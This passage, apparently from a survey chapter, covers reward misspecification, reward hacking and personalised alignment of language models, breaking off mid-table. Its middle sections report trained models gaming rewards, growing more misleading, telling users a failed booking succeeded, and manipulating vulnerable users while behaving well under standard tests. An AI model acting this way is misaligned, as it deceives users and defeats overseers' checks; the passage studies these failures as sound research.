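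None of the models tolerates an error about how actions change the situation, or about the discount rate, which determines how much less a future reward counts than an immediate one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that however small such an error is, the learned reward function can be 0.5 from the true one, on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1. At 0.5, the two are almost unrelated. In 2022 they had presumed that small errors of this kind would have small effects.

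Even a small change in the discount rate can matter a lot. Suppose a reward function gives 900 points for entering a certain street and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. For a driver who values each step's reward at 90% of the previous step's, the penalty is worth −900 on entry, so the two cancel out, and we can't tell from the driver's trips whether they are part of the reward function. If a planner then uses 91%, the penalty is worth −910, and entering the street loses 10 points, which could easily outweigh the real differences between routes.

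This is a worst case, and Skalse and Abate suggest avoiding it by allowing only certain reward functions. A value-aware system already restricts them, because its reward must be a weighted sum of a few value scores. No choice of weights can produce the odd pair of rewards unless a grounding contains it. But the true reward function must be among those allowed, and it won't be if the list of values is incomplete.

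*Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) gives a guarantee for weighted sums of this kind. The number of comparisons needed to find someone's weights grows with the number of values and with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The guarantee holds only if people answer as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

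Suppose a program infers scores from people's choices between pairs of options, using a logistic model of how the score gap affects the choice. People follow that model 90% of the time and answer at random otherwise, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, but the program doesn't account for the random answers. It will estimate a true score gap of 3 as 2.28, and a true gap of 0.5 as 0.45. The larger gap shrinks by 24% and the smaller by 10%, which distorts the trade-off between them. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimates more precise but doesn't correct this error.

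### Trained systems that exploit faulty rewards

An early program playing a boat-racing game scored highly by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course. In recent experiments, researchers could measure such failures while training a model.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of grid puzzles from 2017 into text for language models. Each puzzle has an observed reward, which the model receives, and a hidden one, which measures what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, the designer wants the model to do laps of a small track, and the model earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. It can also earn points without doing laps, by repeatedly stepping onto an arrow and back off.

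The researchers trained open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. Before training, the models scored near the bottom on both measures. Afterwards, the two largest earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, whereas full laps would have earned a hidden reward of about 50. The researchers stopped the 14-billion-parameter runs early to save money. Across the puzzles, they also tried giving credit for single steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their past moves and adding randomness, but none of these changes eliminated the failures.

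Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, because the models find the exploit at once and never try a full lap. But in their results, a much larger model that completed laps without any training on the puzzle had a hidden reward of 48.4 and an observed reward of only 24.1, barely more than the exploit earned. This small difference in observed reward may be a second cause, since even a thorough search might have settled on the exploit.

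El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested an omission more like the one in the twelve-unit example. Two models with 8 billion parameters wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and a simulated audience of 20 personalities picked the version it preferred. The researchers trained the models on the winning texts and, in one variant, on the audience's reasons too. They told the models to stay truthful, but truthfulness didn't count towards winning.

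The table shows some results for that variant. The gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against the original exceeded 50%. Another language model judged which texts were misleading.

| Model and task | Gain | Misleading before training | Misleading after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
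| Llama, sales | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from the first row, where the rate rose by about three percentage points. In the last row, the model won more often and misled less. Omitting a value does harm only if neglecting it helps the system win. The gain in sales seems real, since human readers preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, but the audiences in the other two tasks were only simulated.

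*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found larger effects in models that process both images and text. In one setting with a 2-billion-parameter model, the training reward kept rising while the score from a more reliable judge fell, and the rate of reward hacking reached 42.6%. Hacking was even more common among outputs whose reward had risen during training. This suggests that training reinforced the exploits and that they were not just left over from a weak starting model.

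Another survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), cites a comparison of two related DeepSeek models on tasks that involve tools. DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, and a version with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The survey calls this result suggestive because the comparison covers only one family of models.

### What the safeguards catch

A program can keep several sets of weights that fit the evidence and ask the user when those sets would lead to different actions. This would help the Roadworld driver who ignored fuel but got a weight of 0.15 on it, because the program would ask before sending her down a slower road to save fuel. But all the sets may share the same mistake. In the twelve-unit example, a system that is unsure how to weigh the first two values will still give the third nothing. If the model of how people choose is wrong, the sets can also converge on the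 wrong weights as more data come in.

Asking people about new behaviour, as SVSL-P does, can reveal mistakes that stored data can't, but people can only judge what they notice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users, some of whom wanted to book a ticket. The booking tool failed, but the users couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, because admitting the failure lowered its ratings.

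In another of their tests, only 2% of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as continuing to take drugs. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and behaved well with almost everyone else. A developer who interviewed 50 random users would have a 36% chance of meeting none of these users.

Testing a model on held-out judgements shows whether it has only memorised its data, but such tests usually count every mistake equally. Some mistakes are harmless, such as misjudging an action the system would never take. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that how much harm an error does depends on the starting policy and the learning algorithm as well as the reward, and that some errors even help training. Measures that took harm into account usually predicted a language model's performance after RLHF better than standard measures did.

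Tests of behaviour can also make a model look safer than it is. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative chatbots often did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test results but removed little of the harmful behaviour. A model can even score well by accident. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's puzzles, a model scored highly for not avoiding an off-switch, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch for an item to collect.

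People can read and correct an explicit model. A fire officer could find the reversed sign in the Firefighters rules, and the driver could delete a weight on fuel that she doesn't recognise. But few people could say whether 0.15 is right when the figure depends on the units. Some will accept a wrong description of themselves if the explanation sounds convincing, as one of Yun and colleagues' participants did. Showing people the consequences as well as the weights may help. Equal weights on two values look reasonable, but someone who sees a plan that spends 6, 6 and 0 might ask why the third gets nothing.

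Correcting one error in a specification can also lead a system to exploit others. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), when researchers blocked language models' exploits, the models turned to the remaining gaps in the reward. Training on the correct reward suppressed the visible cheating, but it returned quickly when the researchers restored the faulty reward. After each correction, developers therefore need to check the retrained system for new exploits as well as the one they fixed.

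## Adapting language models to users with different values

Suppose Ana and Ben each ask a chatbot whether to take a better-paid job in a distant city. Ana wants to advance her career, and Ben wants to stay near his parents. If the chatbot has no information about them, it will probably give both the same advice. That advice reflects its **default values**, the priorities it shows when nobody has specified whose priorities it should follow.

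Training a language model on pooled approval makes default priorities hard to avoid. RLHF amounts to a vote by Borda count among the people who compare answers, and every user then gets the kind of answer that won. The model's pretraining text also shapes its priorities.

### What chatbots prefer by default

*Growth First, Care Second?* measured these defaults with 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit forums, one each on careers, friendship, men and women. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and a program grouped the 2,288 resulting labels into four broad values: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash then had to pick one option in every dilemma.

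The researchers calculated a winning rate for each value by averaging how often a model picked it over each value it competed with. For example, a model that picks growth over connection in 60% of dilemmas, over security in 55% and over achievement in 50% has a winning rate of 55% for growth. Connection had the lowest winning rate in all three models. Growth beat both connection and security overall, but its lead over achievement was too small to be significant. These results suggest that the models' advice would tend to suit Ana but not Ben.

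The study found a shared tendency in three models, but it has no human baseline, so it can't show how far that tendency departs from what people would recommend. People often write to a friendship forum because a friend has treated them badly, and sensible human advisers might tell many of them to leave too. The models also had to choose without explaining themselves or asking questions, which is not how a chatbot normally gives advice.

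### A written profile of the user

To give Ben different advice, the system has to store something about him, and text is the easiest form for him to check. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had one language model read some of a person's past ratings and write a profile, a short description of the values that might explain them. They trained a second model, with 9 billion parameters, to predict the person's other ratings from this profile. A new user has to supply at least two ratings, but could instead write the profile directly.

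A summary loses information, so the researchers measured how much. Let $L_{\text{none}}$ be the average prediction error when the model knows nothing about the person, $L_{\text{profile}}$ the error with the profile, and $L_{\text{ratings}}$ the error with the past ratings themselves. The share of useful information that the profile keeps is

$$\frac{L_{\text{none}}-L_{\text{profile}}}{L_{\text{none}}-L_{\text{ratings}}}$$

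With errors of 1.00, 0.85 and 0.80, the profile would keep 75%. The best profiles kept more than 70% on all four of the large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgements. In the moral judgements dataset, however, the researchers treated each value, right or duty as a separate rater, rather than each person, so a good profile only had to restate it.

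Age, gender and other demographic facts did little to improve predictions, except that political affiliation predicted political opinions well. Using a few shared profiles sometimes worked nearly as well as giving each person their own. On the toxicity data, sorting people into two profiles kept 60% of the useful information, and eight profiles worked about as well as one per person. People in the hate speech data were harder to group this way.

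Sorensen and colleagues checked whether the profiles meant what they appeared to mean by asking another language model to match two profiles with two sets of predictions. It was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, although the test used the profiles whose predictions differed most. The researchers also propose that users could in principle correct a profile they disagreed with, but they did not test this, and several different profiles can fit the same few ratings.

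A complete profile may also be too much for a chatbot to use. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, start from the 57-question survey based on Schwartz's theory and pass on only the values that matter for the question at hand. Let $u_v$ be the user's score for value $v$, measured from that user's own average, and let $r_v$ be 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on how relevant a language model judges the value to be. The system calculates

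$$s_v=u_v\cdot r_v$$

and puts the two values with the highest results into the prompt. Take Ben's question about the distant job:

| Value | Ben's score | Relevance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for people close to him | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Personal security | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Tradition | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement | −0.6 | 1 | −0.6 |

The chatbot is instructed to favour care and security and to give less priority to achievement. Ben rated tradition highest, but it is left out because the question doesn't involve it. However, if care were the only relevant value that Ben rated above his average, the formula, taken literally, would wrongly put an irrelevant value with a result of 0 in second place.

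The researchers tested this on invented dilemmas, using 152 real profiles that they chose to be as varied as possible from a representative US sample of 959 people. They also tried two ways of changing the model itself. The first, activation steering, adds a computed direction for each chosen value to the model's internal activity while it writes. The second trains a small add-on for each value with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

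One language model rated the values in each answer, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the user's order of values. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. Another model rated the logic of each answer from 1 to 5.

| What the 8-billion-parameter chatbot received | Correlation with the user's values | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
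| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| The two selected values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| The two selected values, with activation steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| The two selected values, with trained add-ons | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Selecting values therefore worked better than supplying the whole profile. Even the best method served some users better than others, with a correlation ranging from 0.41 to 0.61 depending on the user's top value. Self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement, were the hardest to express. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values conflict with the model's cautious, prosocial defaults. That fits poorly with the Reddit results, where connection lost most often, but the two studies used different models, dilemmas and measures.

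Many questions can be answered without adapting to the user's values. In a sample of real chatbot requests, researchers found a conflict between values in 25% of those that asked for personal advice.

Commercial chatbots already store text about their users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites ChatGPT's custom instructions, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, and its memory feature from 2024. Ben could use custom instructions to tell the chatbot that family comes first. But he would have to think to do this himself, and he would have no measure of how much weight family should have relative to his other priorities.

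### A vector of numbers

People can find it easier to choose between two answers than to describe what they value. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, turn a user's choices into a list of numbers, $z$, without describing them in words. One network, the encoder, computes $z$ from several of the user's comparisons. A reward model then scores answers for that user, using the Bradley–Terry formula with $z$ as an extra input:

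$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B\mid z)=\frac{e^{r(A,z)}}{e^{r(A,z)}+e^{r(B,z)}}$$

The encoder and the reward model learn together, from data that show which comparisons came from the same person. Training maximises

$$\mathbb E\big[\log P(y\mid A,B,z)\big]-D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid\text{answers})\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is high when the vector helps predict the user's choices $y$. The encoder produces a distribution $q$ over plausible vectors rather than a single vector, and the second term penalises $q$ for being far from a standard distribution $p$. This makes the encoder less likely to assign each user an arbitrary code.

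A new user answers two to eight questions from a fixed list, and the system needs no retraining. In simulated robot tasks, letting the program pick the most informative questions halved the number needed for the same performance.

The table shows how often reward models built on GPT-2 predicted the choices of simulated users. Each user judged answers by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty.

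| Simulated population | One score for everyone | One range of scores for everyone | User vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of user | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Four kinds of user | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

The researchers had removed the comparisons that all the users agreed on, so a single score for everyone was bound to do badly. A more informative result is that the vector's advantage shrank from 25 percentage points to 8 when the number of user types rose from two to four, and real users may not fall into types at all.

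Poddar and colleagues trained policies on the personal rewards in their robot tasks. They trained only the reward model in their language tests, so the language results don't show how a chatbot would answer.

Ben can't read the vector that represents him, so if it's wrong, he can only answer more questions and hope that it improves. Vectors may also be more reliable for some users than for others. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents a reward model that relies more on a user's vector when it contains a clearer signal about that user.

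### Several rewards, weighted at use

A developer can instead keep a separate reward for each quality of an answer and let the user set the weights, as the route planner does with time and fuel. Vamplew and colleagues describe language models tuned this way for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness, and one system with 19 objectives, including honesty, verbosity and safety.

Training a model for every possible set of weights would be expensive. Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed a shortcut: tune one copy of the model for each objective, then average the copies' parameters. If $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters of the copy tuned for objective $i$, a user with weights $w_i$ gets the model

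$$\theta=\sum_i w_i\theta_i$$

A developer can train one copy of a language model for helpfulness and another for humour, then average their parameters using the user's weights. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on humour, a parameter that is 2.0 in the helpful copy and 1.0 in the humorous one becomes 1.7. The developer needs comparisons of responses for each objective but no training data from the new user, who only supplies the weights.

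Users can read these weights and change them at any time. They may still not know what a weight of 0.7 will do, because that depends on the units of the rewards and on how the averaged model behaves. The list of objectives is also fixed in advance, so Ben can't give closeness to family more weight if no copy was tuned for it.

### One model per group, or one model for the worst-off group

Users with similar priorities can share a model. Poddar and colleagues mention a system by Shangbin Feng and others that uses smaller language models trained on data from particular communities. A new user needs to supply only enough information for the system to choose a community. A description of the community is easy to read, but someone who fits the community badly can do little except switch to another.

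Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, also sort people into groups, but they use the groups to train a single chatbot for everyone. Their starting point is an impossibility result. Let $\phi^*$ be the parameters of a reward model fitted to everybody's comparisons, and $\phi_u^*$ those of a model fitted only to group $u$. They prove that

$$\lVert\phi^*-\phi_u^*\rVert\ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

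where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the population, $\epsilon$ measures how far its preferences stand out from those of the others, and $D$ limits the size of the features that describe an answer. In a population split 80 to 20 between two groups, the guaranteed mismatch is four times as large for the minority as for the majority. A further theorem turns this mismatch into a minimum loss in how well the trained chatbot serves the group.

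One score can't match two groups that disagree, and the guaranteed loss grows as a group gets smaller or more distinctive. If $\epsilon$ is tiny, so is the guaranteed loss, and a single reward may be good enough.

The method first finds the groups with an expectation–maximisation algorithm that fits a separate reward model for each group. The later model of Swiss train travellers uses an adapted version of this algorithm, which fits a set of weights for each group instead.

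It then trains the chatbot's policy $\pi$ to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb E_\pi[r_u]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The last term keeps the chatbot close to the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In each round, the program finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the chatbot a little on that group's reward model.

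This comparison between groups needs more care than it gets in the published algorithm. Only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores affect the predicted preferences, so the program could learn scores for one group that are all ten points higher without changing its predictions. It would then hardly ever count that group as the worst off. Developers would first have to put the groups' scores on a common scale, which would require someone to decide what counts as equally well served.

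In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated people wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. These two preferences are easy to satisfy together, unlike Ana's and Ben's.

A larger test used a 7-billion-parameter model and three pairs of user groups, with GPT-4 simulating the users. The accuracy columns in the table come from one pair. The win rates, averaged here over all three pairs, show how often GPT-4, judging by each group's standards, preferred the trained chatbot's answer to the original model's.

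| Training | Reward accuracy, larger group | Reward accuracy, smaller group | Win rate, larger group | Win rate, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward, groups 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| One reward, groups 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| One reward, groups 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 56.6% | 57.2% |

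With a single reward, the smaller group did worse as its share fell. At 10:1, the chatbot served that group worse than the untrained model had. MaxMin-RLHF helped both groups, but the researchers describe learning the groups from an even mix of users, so the closest comparison is the 1:1 row. There, MaxMin-RLHF leads by 1.4 points for one group and 4.3 for the other. With only 50 test prompts, chance could easily produce a difference this large in any one comparison. The experiment also doesn't show whether the grouping step would find a group that supplies only a tenth of the data.

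Later work has moved away from focusing only on the worst-served group. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) presents a method that adjusts each group's influence according to how well the model has served it so far. In the researchers' tests, this method had the highest fairness scores and was competitive on alignment with the groups. They used a 2-billion-parameter model and questions from the Pew Research Center's global surveys, and they note that groups may be unusually easy to reconcile on such questions.

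A 2026 conference paper by Kazusato Oko and colleagues, which *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees* cites, defends ordinary RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner" in its title. This need not contradict Chakraborty and colleagues, since a method can produce a high average benefit and still fail a small group.

### Data that record who disagrees

All the methods that learn from ratings need data showing which ratings came from the same person, and preference datasets often leave this out. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was an early attempt to fill the gap. Its 1,500 English-speaking participants came from varied regions and backgrounds, and included samples chosen to match the census in the UK and the US. They filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot, then talked to language models, often about controversial subjects, and rated the answers. An anonymous label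 links each rating to the participant's profile.

Participants also separately rated qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity, and said how important each one was to them. Vamplew and colleagues suggest using these statements to build a personal scoring rule for each user. They caution that all the dataset's conversations are in English and all its participants were online workers. The version Sorensen and colleagues used has only about six ratings per person, and their results on it were noisy.

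A harder problem is that people can only choose among the answers they see. If a grieving user wants a chatbot to mention faith but every answer is secular, their choice reveals nothing about that wish. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied this problem at Meta in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, with 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

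One study compared people's preferences with language models' answers on two dimensions that explain much of the variation between people in the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. For everyday requests, such as travel tips or help with writing, participants chose among answers written to represent both ends of a dimension and the middle, plus a standard model answer. People in every country were spread across all combinations of these values. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers were on the secular, self-expressive side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models.

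Some of the spread in people's scores must be noise, because each person saw only 20 requests, of which perhaps seven concerned a given dimension. Someone who chose at random among the three written answers would typically score about 0.15 from the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. The models' scores would scatter less because they averaged more requests. But noise can't explain why all the models' scores are in the same corner.

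This uniformity carries over to preference data. When a model produced four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, and survival values in 30%. When the researchers then asked a single model for four answers at once "that represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the instruction named neither kind of value.

They also trained models on the requests from PRISM. With the original answers, which came from 21 models, four common training methods were poor at moving a model towards a chosen end of either dimension. All four worked much better with the deliberately varied answers. Better algorithms alone would therefore not have helped, because comparisons between the original answers lacked the necessary information.

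Zhang and colleagues used the new procedure to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. People explained their choice in writing in 44% of cases. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers. This overlap helps researchers find groups, since two people who never judge the same answers give little direct evidence of whether they disagree.

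### Training in a single value

If developers can train a model to express a value more strongly, they could build a separate version or add-on for each value and combine them for each user. This works well only if changing one value doesn't affect the others. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that holds for 15 values, from empathy and honesty to deception and violence.

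They took four existing preference datasets and had a language model list the values in every answer. For each target value, they kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed it, and marked that answer as preferred even if the original raters had rejected it. They used DPO to train eight open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters on each set. The sets ranged from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy. Human annotators found the target value in about 77% of the sampled answers overall, but in only 38% for empathy, perhaps because people expect empathy from every chatbot.

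The trained models wrote texts on political issues, and the researchers counted how often the target value appeared. The table shows the average over all 15 values for two versions of one model.

| Model | No change | Instruction in the prompt | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before chat training | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| Mistral, after chat training | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

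For the finished chatbot, an instruction produced most of the change, and training alone had very little effect. This fits Poole and Jahanbakhsh's finding that prompts and training work best together. It also suggests starting with the prompt, which takes fewer resources and is easier to undo.

Training a model to express one value also changed its expression of others. Models trained for justice also expressed fairness, and those trained for creativity also expressed innovation. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed.

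The effects on safety were harder to guess from a value's name. The researchers sent each model harmful requests from a standard set of 500. Training for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy made the models refuse more often, while training for violence or deception made them refuse less often. Training for creativity lowered refusals even more. A user who only wanted livelier stories might therefore get a model more willing to help with a crime.

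All the value-trained models also showed more empathy and validated users more than the originals did, which Arora and colleagues interpreted as a sign of greater flattery. They measured empathy and validation with conversations designed to reveal humanlike behaviour, such as claims to have shared a user's experience. The test did not measure whether models agreed with users' false beliefs, which is different from telling users that their feelings make sense. Empathy and validation rose whatever the target value, so the cause may be something the training sets share. The researchers could check this by training a model on random pairs from the same datasets.

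### Predicting, matching and acting

Testing whether a model has adapted requires a person or group to compare it with. The review *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several papers on steerable models that define an objective without specifying whose values are the reference. Even with a clear reference, a model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, showed this by varying only the wording of a prompt. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, covering 13 combinations of language and country. One prompt stated that the user came from the country, another told the model to answer as a person from there, and a third asked it to predict how such a person would answer. The researchers scored each prompt by how much closer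 it moved the model to the country's real answers:

$$\text{improvement}=d(B,H)-d(R,H)$$

Here $B$ is the model's answer to an English prompt that names no country, $R$ is its answer to the new prompt, $H$ is the distribution of human answers, and $d$ is a distance that ranges from 0 to 1.

| Model | User's country given | Answering as a person from there | Predicting a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
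| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

GPT-5.4 improved ten times as much when it was asked to predict an answer as when it was only told where the user lived. It evidently had information about the country that it didn't apply to the user. That may be right, because nobody had asked it to adapt, and a user from Jordan may not share the majority view there. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on how much a model should adapt. But predicting answers well is clearly not evidence that a model personalises well.

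Even the best prompts left most of the distance, which fell from 0.343 to 0.270 for GPT-5.4. Some of the remaining distance was unavoidable because each model gave a single answer, while people in a country give different answers. If 62% of people choose one option and 38% another, the best single answer is still 0.38 away from the country's distribution of answers.

Surveys can also ask which values an AI system should respect. In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) asked 112 people and five language models about 56 values in settings such as healthcare and education. People often wanted an AI assistant to respect national security, but the models mostly rejected it. The model that best matched people's answers reached an F1 score of 0.529, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, the researchers compared answers separately for 28 combinations of country and setting, so each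 human average is based on about four people. A model's answers about values also don't show what it will do when a user asks for help.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh came closest to testing behaviour, since they rated the advice itself. They also checked their automatic ratings with people. In one study, 51 participants each read ten answers and rated how strongly particular values came through, on a scale from 1 to 6. Selecting two values for the prompt raised the ratings of those values from 4.44 to 4.62, a gain of 0.19 before rounding. The effect was small but specific, since ratings of the other values hardly changed. The same method had raised the automatic correlation from 0.13 to 0.37, which looks like a much bigger change. Because the two numbers measure different things, someone who saw only the correlation could easily overestimate what a reader would notice.

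The trained add-ons had the best automatic score, but the participants did not rate the values in their answers. In a separate study, people rated the logic of those answers 3.88 out of 5, while the language model used as a judge rated it 3.41, so the judge's lower ratings may explain part of the apparent loss of quality.

A test closer to real use would let people bring their own dilemmas and compare adapted advice with ordinary advice without knowing which is which. Researchers could ask for their judgment again some weeks later, since advice that matches a person's priorities can be pleasant to read and still turn out badly.

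## When one user's values affect other people

Suppose Ben asks his chatbot how to get his sister to do more for their ageing parents. The chatbot has learned that he puts family first, and it has his account of the situation. Its answer may change his sister's life as much as his own, but nothing in the system represents her.

### Four ways in which values are social

Tzeng and Dignum note that culture, society and major life experiences shape people's values, and that people's behaviour shapes them in turn.

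People learn what a value means from one another, and they need to share roughly the same meaning to argue about it. If Ben and his sister disagree about what is fair, a system trained on Ben's personal definition can predict what he will judge fair, but that prediction gives his sister no reason to agree with him. A system that learns personal meanings should therefore be able to tell its user where most people would disagree.

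Priorities also cluster by group, as they did among the Swiss train travellers, so a system can use a group's weights as its first guess about a user. That guess becomes a stereotype if the system doesn't revise it, and users can't correct a guess they never see.

Many values, such as benevolence, are about how to treat other people. If Ben gives benevolence a high weight, the system can infer that he wants to do right by his sister, but it needs information from outside his profile to learn what she wants. A low weight is a harder problem because other people may bear the risk of the user's choice. If a driver gives pedestrians' safety a weight of zero, a system that uses a weighted sum will ignore their safety.

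Finally, values change through contact and argument. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of growing environmental awareness, which may lead people to put sustainability ahead of values they used to rank higher. A profile can therefore go out of date. A system that shows people only what fits their profile may also keep them from encounters that would have changed their minds.

### What alignment research assumes about values

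Most alignment research barely addresses any of this. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) looked for the theory of values implied by the field's papers. They started from four influential papers on training models with human feedback, including one by Christiano and colleagues, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They describe their sample as 100 commonly cited papers but annotated 94. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered questions about it. The last column shows how often the two readers gave the same answer.

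| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement between readers |
|---|---|---|
| Names no particular group whose values count | 91% | 80% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Lets preferences stand in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Doesn't define or describe values | 79% | 75% |
| Describes values "thinly" | 66% | 53% |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% |

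A thin description treats a value as something to calculate with, while a thick one covers how people in a particular society live by it. Only 3% of the papers had a thick description.

The researchers conclude that the field has taken its view of people from economics. In this view, each person has a stable set of preferences that fit on a single scale, acts to satisfy them as much as possible, and reveals them by choosing. Values are seen as belonging to individuals, and culture has little role.

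The results on measurement, preferences and utility are fairly reliable, but those in the last two rows are not, because the readers agreed on only about half the papers there. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the figures they list for individual questions average 70%. The choice of starting papers also made some of the results likely. Papers that cite methods for learning from preferences tend to use preferences, and the researchers say the figure for utility maximisation is unsurprising.

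Value-aware systems avoid part of the criticism because they name and define their values. But most still give each person fixed weights and add everything up into one number. Smart and colleagues reserve the word "pluralism" for the view that values can't be reduced in this way.

They discuss two alternatives. One is psychological, with Schwartz's theory as the main example. They find the theory closer to economics than it looks, because it proposes a fixed set of universal values, which stay much the same throughout adult life, and ranks them to settle conflicts.

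Smart and colleagues prefer an approach from anthropology. David Graeber described value as the way people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves, in a form that their society recognises. On this account, a value such as care for one's parents includes a range of practices. In one household a child may move back home, while in another the children may share the cost of a nurse. A weight of 0.9 on "care" would hide this difference. But Smart and colleagues don't explain how a system could turn a thick description into a decision, which they leave to future work.

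### The reply from measurement and autonomy

One advantage of preferences is that claims about them are testable. If a planner predicts that Ben will take the highway, his next trip can show that the prediction was wrong. A rich account of what the countryside means to his village is much harder to test. Smart and colleagues' readers could hardly agree on which descriptions were thick.

A system that follows a community's values also raises a moral problem, because someone has to state what those values are, and members who disagree may lose out. Ben's sister, for example, may not want to live as her family expects. A system that follows her own choices at least doesn't hold her to their tradition.

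Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) make a similar case for personalised language models in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*. They call the usual practice the "tyranny of the crowdworker" because typically fewer than 100 people give the feedback, following guidelines from a few developers. Users who can adjust a model are less subject to those people's priorities and gain some control over the technology.

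They define personalisation by adding one term to a formula. An ordinary language model gives each possible next word $w_t$ a probability that depends on the words before it. In a personalised model, the probability also depends on the user, $U_i$:

$$p(w_t\mid w_{<t})\quad\text{becomes}\quad p(w_t\mid w_{<t},\,U_i)$$

The new term covers one person, so Ben's sister can affect the answer only through what Ben writes about her or what the model learned in training.

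The appeal to autonomy is strongest when users deliberately say what they want. Kirk and colleagues distinguish between this and inferring preferences from behaviour, and don't assume a personalised model will do what its user would endorse on reflection.

### Benefits and risks

Kirk and colleagues pair most benefits with a risk:

| Who is affected | Benefit | Related risk |
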